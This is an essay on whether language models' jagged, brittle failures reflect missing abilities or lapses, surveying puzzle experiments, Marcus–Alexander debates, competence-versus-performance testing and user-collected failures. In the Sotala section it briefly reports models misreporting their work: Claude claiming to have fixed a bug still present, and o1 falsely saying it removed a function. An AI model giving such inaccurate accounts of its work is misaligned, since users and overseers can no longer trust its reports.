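# Idiot-savant and brittleness arguments about language models: are their failures of degree or of kind?

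## What it means for a failure to be of degree or of kind

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, solve problems that defeat nearly every human expert but get wrong some questions that a child would get right. By November 2026, AI had helped to produce machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and there was a report of a formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in the proof checker Lean. That month, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contrasted these results with a question about a picture of coffee mugs, which asked how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several models, from more than one company, got it wrong.

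If such an error is a failure of degree, the model has the ability to count mugs but uses it unreliably, as a tired person might, or has not yet developed it far enough. If it is a failure of kind, something in the structure of the system is missing or different, and more of the same training will not supply it. Kelly and colleagues raise nearly the same question about their own test, asking whether models lack the capability or fail to use it consistently. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "different in kind" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

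### How a language model learns and answers

A language model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple units turn an input into an output by repeated arithmetic. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the basic training. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A second program compares this prediction with the actual word and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make that word a little more probable. These strengths are numbers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. To write, the trained model picks a probable word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers also train the model on human feedback, adjusting the network according to which of several replies people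 prefer.

A model's training distribution is the texts and tasks it learned from and how often each kind occurred. Anything unlike them is "out of distribution". Bhatia (2026) gives a small example in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*. He trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The training data was a million "sentences", each a random starting board followed by the moves a teacher algorithm used to solve it. He then tested the model on 3,000 new boards. It solved 2,998, and on 2,996 it played exactly the teacher's moves. It could not have memorized the answers, since the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards.

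Then he gave it a board one move away from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities above 97 percent.

The cause is that Bhatia made the boards by random shuffling, which almost never leaves the tiles nearly in order. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million probably contained none. The boards that are easiest for a person were therefore among the most unusual for this model. Ordinary data can have similar gaps. Clock photographs on the internet, for example, tend to show a few times of day, such as ten past ten. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) gives this as part of the reason a leading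 model in Stanford's AI Index could solve graduate physics questions but read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever steps lead to correct answers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, dates the first such model to late 2024 in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he explains that these models learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies. The method suits mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong, better than most of everyday life, so one would expect it to raise ability unevenly.

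### Where the vocabulary comes from

In 1988, before language models, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks but struggle with seemingly basic ones, and that high-level reasoning needed less computation than perception. Researchers came to use "brittleness" for a related fault, in which a skill does not carry over to a closely related task. The narrower sense that matters most for language models is a sharp drop in performance after a change to the problem that should not matter.

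The best-known cases from the 2010s involved image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) review them in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found alterations that no person could see but that reliably made a classifier mislabel an image. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such systems had built a "Potemkin village" and that they work on naturally occurring data but fail elsewhere. That conclusion, reached a decade before the mugs example, already treated the failures as ones of kind.

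"Idiot savant" was a term for a person who combined a disability with one extraordinary skill, such as naming the weekday of any date across several centuries. The term is offensive, and "savant syndrome" has replaced it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that much of the autistic community, after long experience of the stereotype, finds the newer concept deeply problematic too. The philosopher Susan Schneider applied the comparison to machines. She uses "savant system" for a system that exceeds people in some abilities and falls well below them in others, and *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider 2026) counts present language models among these. In an interview with Markowitz, she described today's systems as brilliant at some things and "shockingly deficient at others". She contrasts savant systems with artificial general intelligence in a strict sense, meaning a system that nobody could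 tell from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks.

The most common word for uneven ability is now "jagged". In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reporting an experiment with office professionals, described a "jagged technological frontier": AI does some tasks easily but cannot yet do others that seem about as hard. Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves in *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post of 25 July 2024. He gave examples of a model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9, another that counted two r's in "barrier", and systems that could identify thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it, according to *Phrase*, O'Toole's 2026 note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

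Jaggedness is measured against human skills, which are themselves uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines it so that a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. Calling a model jagged therefore describes how its abilities compare with people's, but not why they differ or whether the difference will last.

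### Four claims under one phrase

Calling a failure one of kind may mean that the architecture cannot compute the answer. Calling it one of degree then means that the architecture can compute the answer, that the trained model sometimes does, and that the error is a lapse. Repeated tests can help distinguish the two. If a model answers correctly on some runs, and continues to do so on new versions of the question where a lucky guess is unlikely, then the architecture can compute the answer, at least for problems of that size.

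No number of failures can establish a limit on what a type of network can do, because a model that fails every time may only lack the right training. That requires a mathematical proof. Bhatia's model failed on the simplest board with great confidence, but it had solved another board in 88 correct moves, so it would be odd to conclude that the same type of network cannot produce a one-move solution. A proof has to state whether the model may write out intermediate steps, because each step adds computation beyond that of a single prediction.

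The mechanism claim is that the model can reach the answer, but by a different process from the one people use. The corresponding degree reading is that the processes are alike in the respects that matter, and that the model's errors resemble human slips of memory and attention. Correct answers are weak evidence for either reading, since different processes can produce the same answer. The Yale Review describes a network that classified skin lesions with high accuracy but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one.

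Errors are more informative. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that image classifiers fooled by invisible alterations were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. A comparable test for language models is to change a problem's surface details while keeping its logic fixed, and to give both versions to people as well. Finding that the same changes hurt models and people would support the view that the failures are of degree, while finding that models stumble on changes people hardly notice would support the claim that the mechanism differs. Such evidence is not conclusive, because models learn from human writing and may pick up human errors without sharing the process that produced them. Examining a network's internal workings gives more direct evidence.

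**The error-pattern claim.** A weaker thesis is that, whatever the mechanisms, models' errors fall in different places from people's, with sharp cut-offs where human error rises gradually. Karpathy's post contains a version of this claim, and he wrote there that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. If models' failures are of degree, their accuracy should also decline smoothly as problems get harder. The test is to plot accuracy against difficulty for models and for people. In Bhatia's plot, accuracy is nearly perfect on well-scrambled boards but drops sharply on easy ones, the opposite of what we would expect from people.

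Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, looked for the same pattern in factual knowledge. They gave 30 openly available models of modest size multiple-choice quiz questions at beginner, confirmed and expert levels in each topic. All 30 correctly answered a question about the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly answered one about what is on the pin that Katniss receives from a merchant in *The Hunger Games*. In a pilot comparison, people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while models did about equally badly at every level of their weak topics.

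This is suggestive, but some of the flatness may come from the test. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent on average, so there is little room for a slope on a topic where a model scores close to that. A person quizzed on a film they had never heard of would presumably have flat scores too.

The **persistence claim** is that more of the same training will not remove the failures. The Yale Review quotes a 2022 essay in which Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning argued that training on language alone could not bring a system close to human intelligence, even if it went on until the end of the universe. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Kaj Sotala stated the claim in a title, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. The degree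 reading predicts instead that the failures will shrink from one generation of models to the next, even if unevenly.

Morris and colleagues propose a number that could track this. For each task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*. The result, *z*, says how far the model stands above or below people, and they cap it at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the spread of these values over *N* tasks:

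J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their mean. A model that is equally far ahead of people at everything scores 0. In a worked example with two tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stood 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, so J was 1.50. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 2.29 and 0.47 above, and J fell to 0.91.

The direction of the change favours the degree reading, but Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method, and it is biased toward that reading. The newer model scored 14.25 on a 15-question contest, so its highest result had almost no room to improve, and any progress on the puzzles was bound to make the profile look smoother.

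The record in mathematics is stronger evidence of change. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an OpenAI model scored 55 percent on a grade-school test in 2021, when children aged nine to twelve scored 60 percent. By 2023 the company's best model passed that test with ease, and in 2026 an internal model solved a Millennium Prize problem. A defender of the persistence claim could cite François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning and denies in The Indian Express that AI has general intelligence: "What it has is a lot of different skills." If he is right, training adds skills one by one, and old failures will disappear while new easy tasks keep exposing others at much the same rate. Retesting famous errors therefore cannot settle the question, which requires fresh easy tasks for each generation of models.

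Whether a failure is of degree or of kind also depends on what counts as "the same" training. If it means more random boards, the failure of Bhatia's model would very likely persist, because ten million more would include only about three within 20 moves of the solution. If it can include a batch of nearly solved boards, with the network and the learning method unchanged, the training would probably fix the failure. The same ambiguity arises for language models. Part of their progress in mathematics came from training reasoning models on checkable problems, a stage that earlier models did not have, and the two sides can disagree about whether that was a new ingredient or more training. Neither side's prediction can be tested until someone specifies which training is meant.

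The four claims are separate, so one can accept some and reject others, as Karpathy did in 2024. He said that models fail in a pattern unlike people's, but that these were "not fundamental issues". He thought fixing them would take more than scale, because models did not know what they knew and developers would have to train them to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that models have a different mechanism and a different error pattern, but do not infer low intelligence from either. They compare the case to flight, which evolved several times with different equipment. Although all the different wings can fly, one would expect them to fail in different conditions.

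The word "structural" can blur these distinctions. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness a "structural property of current architectures and scaling paradigms", which sounds like the claim that some answers are beyond what a network can compute. The studies they cite for it concern blind spots in neural networks and abilities that appear unpredictably as models grow. Those studies bear on the error pattern, and perhaps on persistence, but they do not show such a limit. Persistence does not imply a limit either, because a network might be able to represent the correct procedure for counting mugs but never learn it through the usual training.

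## What a single absurd error can prove

The usual argument for a failure of kind starts from one answer so foolish that it seems to settle the matter. With X standing for some subject, such as counting or death, it goes:

1. No one who understood X would make this error.
2. The model makes this error.
3. Therefore the model does not understand X.

If "no one" covers every possible system, the conclusion follows, but the evidence for the first premise comes from people. An adult who sincerely expected a dead cow to be alive again in nine months would be deeply confused about death, and would show it in other ways too. The two sides disagree partly about whether the same answer shows the same confusion in a language model. The conclusion also doesn't establish a failure of kind, since a beginner does not understand X either. That requires a further premise, that more of the same training would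 not supply what is missing.

Gary Marcus makes that addition in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had been collecting GPT-3's mistakes since 2020 with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and the cow example is one of theirs. Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. GPT-3 wrote that burying the cow would take a few hours and the birth of a new one nine months, so the answer was nine months. In another test, a lawyer due in court has stained suit trousers and a clean, very stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer decides to wear the bathing suit.

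Marcus attributed such errors to "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He agreed that newer versions were more likely to get any given example right, but he thought this came from larger collections of word sequences and saw no reason to believe that the underlying problem had been solved. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more cautious in her 2026 essay in The Yale Review, where she stresses how inconsistent the errors are. A model may answer a question perfectly but struggle with a rewording that means the same to a person, or summarize a real book and a nonexistent one with equal confidence. She concludes that whatever world models these systems have, if any, "are not like ours", which leaves open whether the systems lack anything.

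Inconsistency is better evidence for her claim than foolishness would be. A person with a false belief about X should get the question wrong however it is worded. If a system gets it right in only some wordings, a defender of the degree reading will point out that the system has something that works, and a defender of the kind reading will point out that the wording affects whether the system uses it.

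Mitchell also observes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, while in AI it does not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long made a related point. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports an interview in which he says that people who perform one sophisticated task can usually perform others, but that we can't infer the same of machines. If so, neither success nor failure at one task would be strong evidence about a machine's neighbouring abilities. The argument that the cow error shows a general ignorance of death therefore relies on a correlation that Mitchell and Brooks say machines lack.

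### Whether people who understand make such errors

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attacked the first premise in 2022, arguing that people have world models if anything does, yet make errors of this sort whenever they are not at their best. He once dreamed that his bride had not turned up to their wedding and that he married a friend instead so as not to disappoint the guests, which made perfect sense in the dream. Drawing on the writer Sarah Constantin, he added that most waking adults make similar mistakes when they are not concentrating. Kaj Sotala gives a good example in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. During a power cut, he began to think that he could play a video game until the electricity came back.

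Alexander also tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who did only a little better than GPT-3, and he pointed out that five-year-olds are not missing a part of the brain. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of thought Alexander was attacking "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other creatures or machines against an inflated picture of what people can do.

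In Alexander's account, world modelling is very deep pattern matching. The brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds layers of abstraction to predict them better. Some of these layers eventually behave like logic, if the person is old enough, educated enough and awake enough to use them. He cited the brain's flexibility as evidence. When one area dies, another can usually take over its work, and readers have a consistent area for reading even though writing is too recent for evolution to have produced one. On this view, GPT-3 got the cow wrong because its patterns were shallow, and a larger network might have deeper ones. He was close to 50 percent confident in this account, and he objected that Marcus treated the question as nearly closed.

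He restated the view in 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. A brain learns largely by predicting what its senses will deliver next, and a language model learns by predicting the next token. The best way to predict what a tiger will do is to know things about tigers. So the phrase "next-token predictor" describes how a model was trained but doesn't specify what it learned. Grunewald (2023) objects similarly to the word "just" in *Against LLM Reductionism*. He agrees that models match patterns in a sense, but argues that it doesn't follow that they only memorize and cannot handle anything new, as "just pattern matching" suggests.

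Pattern matching can do more than the phrase suggests. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave language models passages in which nonsense strings replaced most or all of the content words. The models recovered much of the meaning from the structure that remained, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". This is good evidence that pattern matching need not be shallow. It is weaker evidence that patterns in text amount to a grasp of death or of how lawyers dress, because a system could be excellent at restoring missing words without having any model of what they describe.

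Marcus replied to Alexander within days in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* He objected that Alexander had described him as claiming proof, when he had claimed only evidence. He argued that companies had given scaling "a really good look" with enormous budgets and the failures continued, which was a reason to consider other approaches. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 percent. In a footnote, he added that human error is the wrong standard for a general intelligence. People are bad at arithmetic, but nobody could claim to have built a general intelligence by building a machine that makes arithmetic errors. He allowed that particular kinds of error can show whether a system is a good model of human cognition.

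The footnote seems right about what to want from a machine, but it changes the argument. The premise that no one who understood X would make the error is a claim about people, so people's slips count against it. Human slips don't count against the different complaint that nobody should rely on a system that goes wrong as dreamers do, but that complaint doesn't address whether the system understands.

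Alexander's comparison of GPT-3 to dreamers and distracted adults also has a weakness. People can answer correctly once they wake up or pay attention, but GPT-3 got the cow question wrong even when instructed to think step by step. The comparison holds only if something else can get the model to answer correctly, as waking does for the dreamer.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists commonly distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the past tense of "swim", and they get lost in long nested sentences because their memory is limited. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so. All three are failures of performance,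 but only the last is also a failure of competence.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between performance and competence, and should borrow the methods of those who study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing of gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated, a test that doesn't require them to use their hands. The babies stared longer at the floating objects.

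The same method can confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing does not depend on the vocal tract, his failure made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

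When machines are compared with people, Firestone recommends equalizing the conditions, whichever side they favor. One way is to give the machine human limits. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool classifiers that received them through a model of the human retina. The alterations also fooled people, at least when they saw the images briefly, so the eye accounted for some of the difference between people and machines.

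Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems less bizarre given that they must choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "grey bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same pictures and a few labels from the list, people's choices matched the machine's labels more often than chance would predict. In other cases, a fair comparison needs different materials for people and machines, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money.

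Firestone also describes a failure that persisted under this treatment. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The networks did little or no better than chance. On one of the problems, people need about six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor the available answers could explain the gap, since people did better despite having worse eyesight, and both chose from the same two labels. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep for these networks, although he accepts that a future test might show otherwise.

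These networks classified images, but Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that models "know" things. In their view, researchers readily suspect that a model lacks competence despite a right answer, but seldom suspect that it has competence despite a wrong one.

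Sometimes the test itself adds a difficulty. Hu and Frank tested whether a model distinguishes "every child has studied" from "every child have studied" in two ways, by asking it which sentence was better and by checking which one it gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, so a model can track grammar better than its answers to questions about grammar suggest. Marcus's lawyer may be a similar case. GPT-3's basic skill was continuing texts, and the prompt reads rather like the start of a comic story, so wearing a bathing suit to court is a plausible continuation even though it is bad advice.

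A model that gives an absurd answer may give a sensible one with more computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can rework its internal state as many times as the user allows before answering. In one test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but has to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars" for the blank, and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The network and the question had not changed, so the first answer did not show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

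Sotala describes a case that is harder to classify. In 2025 he asked five models for the smallest number of moves needed to solve a nine-square sliding puzzle. All of them made illegal moves, and in Claude's solution pieces vanished and came back. But when he first asked in general terms how to solve such a puzzle, Claude named a suitable algorithm. Given the same puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15-move solution. The original failure looks like a lapse of performance, but Sotala thinks the ability to use an available method without a hint is a large part of what models are missing.

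A reader of his post then tried the puzzle under conditions like a model's, writing only text, without pictures or copying and pasting. He lost track of pieces, confused the current position with the target, and backtracked several times before finding 15 moves. He was only one person, and he still had the advantage of seeing the page in two dimensions, but his intermediate steps looked much more like a model's than one would expect from someone who understands sliding tiles.

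The distinction between competence and performance can also excuse too much. If competence means success under ideal conditions, and those conditions are never specified, no failure can count as evidence against it. An excuse is credible when we can name a particular constraint, that constraint is separate from the ability in question, and removing it restores performance without revealing the answer.

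A dispute that Millière and Rathkopf recount shows how much depends on the middle condition. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models got worse at letter-string analogies when the alphabet was shuffled, and they took this as a sign that the models lacked a general competence at analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a program. This is a reasonable defense because it identifies a specific obstacle and can be tested by letting the models run a program. But it defends only their competence at analogy. If the question is how many coffee mugs have no steam, counting is the ability being tested, so the same weakness can't excuse the error.

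If testing the plausible excuses for a failure does not restore performance, as with Nim and the image networks, it is reasonable to conclude that the competence is missing. A screenshot of one absurd answer does not support that conclusion by itself, because the excuses have not yet been tested.

### Strange intelligence

Even under fair conditions, language models may make errors that no person would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect this. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI intelligence "strange", meaning only that AI intelligence doesn't resemble ours. A strange intelligence can combine superhuman ability with surprising errors, even within a single domain.

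Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre error shows a blind spot and little more. They think such errors seem to prove more because of an assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. If all tasks could be ranked by difficulty, and every system could do everything below its own level and nothing above it, one failure on a very easy task would show that the system's level was very low. On that ranking, a classifier that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would be far below human sight, whatever else it could recognize. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the ranking because there are too many kinds of goal and environment, and no principled way to weight them.

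People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. A being immune to them might find human mistakes about the length of two lines ridiculous, but nobody concludes from an illusion that people lack general intelligence. In the discussion of Sotala's post, one commenter suggested that the models' failures could be illusions in text, baffling because human culture has no experience of them, and that models could learn to work around them given the right feedback. Sotala replied that an illusion suggests an odd edge case, while these failures seemed to him central to how the models reason. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, only an intuition from long use.

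His reply points to a gap in the comparison. People know about the classic illusions and can check them with a ruler, and the illusions rarely spoil their reasoning about anything else. For the comparison to hold, a model's errors would have to be similarly contained. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not try to show that they are, and they do not need to, because they claim only that errors alone do not demonstrate a lack of general intelligence.

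If one failure cannot show that a model's general ability is low, one success cannot show that it is high. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but at best those tests track wider abilities only in humans. Mitchell adds that using a test made for people means assuming that the test-taker has not memorized large parts of the internet. Similarly, proving a famous theorem would not show that a model has sound judgement about coffee mugs.

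Chilson and Schwitzgebel's symmetry applies only to inferences about other tasks. On the task itself, a genuine success is still stronger evidence than a failure.

Their position also doesn't fit neatly into either reading of failure. They accept a difference in structure, and they expect AI to keep some weaknesses relative to people for as long as its architecture differs from ours. But a different structure need not be a deficient one. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it solves a problem in a way humans don't. A general procedure for adding would count as competence at addition however much it differed from the human one, whereas a giant table of memorized sums would not, because it couldn't handle a new sum.

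### Templates and models of the problem

Thane Ruthenis, in a passage that Sotala quotes, presents a choice close to the one between a table and a procedure. He writes that people build a detailed model of the actual problem from the bottom up, while language models work from the top down. The models retrieve the stored template that most closely matches the problem, fill in some details, and solve that. In his view, progress has consisted of more templates, closer matches and more detailed filling-in.

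This explains why the errors tend to be sensible answers to some other question, which a bare lack of understanding does not explain. Sotala was inventing a story with Claude about two federal agents investigating a haunted hospital. Claude suggested that they pose as health and safety inspectors. Investigators in fiction often do this, but these two had the legal authority to enter openly. When Sotala pointed this out, Claude agreed at once. In another story Claude gave a toddler the inner life of a much older child, then corrected it without difficulty when asked to rewrite the passage. Sotala thinks Claude was following a stock pattern. The same might be said of his own plan to play video games during a power cut, so relying on templates does not obviously distinguish models from people. Ruthenis allows that people may also start from a stored template, but he thinks they differ from models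 because they then reshape it until it fits the problem.

He then concedes that with a sufficiently expressive collection of templates, a language model would become as reliable as a person, so the two methods converge in the limit. He doubts that anyone would have the resources to get there. He compares the problem to colouring in a shape with a curved outline, using either a pencil or cut-out geometric figures. Enough figures will come as close to the outline as one likes, but a complicated outline needs vastly more of them, while a pencil works for any shape.

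How much more is needed depends on what a template is. Suppose that ten details of a problem matter and each can take ten values. A collection with one template for every combination would need ten billion entries. A solver that could represent each detail separately, and work out how they affect one another, would need to track only ten things. If each template covers a single combination, the number required grows so fast as details are added that the limit is never reached in practice, and the difference is effectively one of kind. But a template can also be abstract, with slots to fill and other templates inside it. The schoolbook method of addition is such a template, and it covers every sum. A collection of abstract templates is hard to distinguish from the deep pattern matching that Alexander thinks the brain does.

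Bhatia's network for the 15 puzzle solved new boards, so it cannot have relied on a stored template for each one. But it could not finish a board that was one move from solved, which a player with a model of the sliding tiles would have done at once.

So Ruthenis describes a difference of kind in how models work, but not in what they can achieve. A difference of kind in achievement would require something that more of the same training will not supply, and by his own account training does supply it, though inefficiently. The degree of inefficiency can be judged by how quickly failures on new combinations fall as training grows. He guessed that the method might be inefficient enough to stall at about the level of GPT-4, which was wrong, since models have gone far beyond it. He was also tentative about his wider forecast, writing in *A Bear Case* (2025) that he was not fully committed to his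 model and was watching for what longer reasoning would bring. Sotala was at first about 70 percent confident that reasoning models would not change the picture, but lowered this to 30 percent at most after discussion with his readers.

### Errors found by searching

The second premise, that the model makes the error, looks like a plain report of fact. But its weight as evidence depends on how somebody came across the error. If a model gets a proportion *p* of some class of questions wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one in *n* questions is

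P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that has an ability but slips on 0.5 percent of questions has a 99.3 percent chance of making at least one error in 1,000 prompts. A model that lacks the ability and gets 20 percent of questions wrong is almost certain to make one too, so finding a single error does little to distinguish the two. Both rates are invented for illustration, since neither reading of failure implies a specific error rate.

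| Prompts tried | Chance of at least one error, at a 0.5% rate | Chance of at least one error, at a 20% rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 20% | 40 |
| 14 | 6.8% | 95.6% | 14 |
| 150 | 52.9% | almost 100% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 1.007 |

The ratio measures how strongly a report of an error supports the view that the model lacks the ability. Someone who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability should be about 98 percent confident that it lacks it after a failure on one randomly drawn prompt. If they instead learn that a search of 1,000 prompts turned up an error, their confidence should rise only from 50 percent to 50.2. A popular chatbot answers far more than a thousand questions a day, and users share the silliest replies, so an absurd answer that reaches the public is normally like the error found by searching.

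The middle rows match the number of prompts that Marcus and Davis tried, about 150 on GPT-3 and 14 on the image generator DALL-E 2. They had no direct access to either system and depended on other people's accounts. To their credit, they published every result, so readers can count the errors, which is much more informative than knowing that there was one. In 150 random prompts, the model that slips would make fewer than one error on average and the other about 30. But Marcus and Davis chose their prompts to try to break the system, so their failure rate applies to prompts of that kind.

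The bet on GPT-4 has the same defect. Alexander declined it because he also expected GPT-4 to fail in many cases, and Marcus later called it a "sucker bet". Both sides predicted the same outcome, so it could not have shown which of them was right.

Selection can just as easily make a model look better than it is. Alexander reran six prompts that an early GPT-3 had failed, and a newer version got four of them right. Davis objected that Alexander had retested only the old failures and so could not have noticed any new ones. If a model had an even chance of answering each of these prompts correctly, rerunning six of its failures would produce three successes on average, even though the model had not changed.

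Sotala regards his examples as strong evidence against current methods, but says that later success on the same tasks would not change his mind at all. Normally, if failing a test is evidence for a view, passing it has to be evidence against that view. His reason is that once the tasks are published, a company can train its next model on them. Success on equally simple unpublished tasks would still have to count against his view.

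Random sampling can also miss failures, because someone must choose which class of questions to sample from. Bhatia's network would have looked almost perfect on random boards alone, because the nearly solved boards it failed on rarely come up. A model that rarely makes errors overall can fail almost every time on one small class of questions, and deliberate searching is a good way to find such classes. After finding an absurd error, one can write new questions of the same type, sample from them at random and count the errors. If the model gets one in 200 wrong, the original error was probably a slip. If it gets most of them wrong, it is failing at that type of question, and the next step is to find out whether more time, a clearer prompt or further training would help.

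## Failures reported by users and what became of them

Few people who post a chatbot's mistake test similar questions and count the errors. Usually they have tried the prompt once or a few times, on a model that its developer will replace within months, and they post the answer because it was silly. But users also find failures that benchmarks miss, because they come across errors in the middle of their own work, while benchmark designers test only what they think of testing, mostly in a form that a program can grade. For example, few designers would think to test whether a model lets a character reach into the pocket of a jacket she has left in a closet.

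### Sotala's collection

The jacket comes from Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, which he posted in April 2025. Sotala wanted a chatbot that could coach people, and he told it to ask exactly one question at a time and keep each reply to one paragraph. Several versions of Claude, and every GPT model up to GPT-4o, kept asking several questions over several paragraphs, even when he repeated the instructions in capital letters. GPT-4.5 seemed to follow the instructions, but he had tried it only briefly.

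Another user, whom Sotala quotes, kept beating o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, at tic-tac-toe. The user won every game with a fork, a move that threatens two lines at once. All the games took place in one conversation, so o1's earlier losses were in its context, but it tried new moves seemingly at random, including mirror images of moves that had already failed. In the last game the user made another fork instead of blocking o1's line, and o1 conceded even though it could have won on its next move.

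Claude repeatedly said it had found the bug in a short script it had written, but returned code with the bug still there. Sotala then found the bug in ten minutes. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, told o1 to stop using an obsolete function. o1 twice said it had removed the function when the code still contained it, and then replaced it with one that does not exist. The software had probably changed too recently for o1's training data to include the change, which would explain the invented replacement but not the false claims that the old function was gone.

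Most of the errors in fiction contradict facts the story had already established. Claude had a character touch an object in her pocket after she had left the jacket in the closet with the object still in it. In a story set on a planet where most people were centuries old, it gave a young character "decades" or "centuries" of experience. In one version, the story had stated the character's age only about 1,000 tokens earlier.

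These cases vary in strength as evidence. The coaching failure recurred across models and wordings, but the jacket error is a single incident. Some cases rest on the reporter's judgement: Sotala thought it illogical for federal agents to pose as health inspectors, but a reader replied that American immigration officers have posed as local police. Nobody recorded how often the models got such things right, so the collection gives no error rates.

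Readers soon retested some of the tasks. OpenAI released o4-mini within days of the post, and it solved Sotala's sliding puzzle. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a reader found that it still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning on, it blocked the fork, and it won when the reader played carelessly. But similar new failures also appeared. In a game of chess, o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves, although the older GPT-4o had played 24 good ones. When Sotala asked Claude Opus 4 to check that a coach's messages had no more than ten sentences, it flagged messages for having fewer than ten.

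Sotala had expected something like this, so he said in advance that later success on his tasks would not be evidence of generality. He predicted that language models would learn whatever developers trained them on and keep failing at other easy tasks. He contrasted this with the kind of prediction he associates with Marcus, that language models will never do some particular thing.

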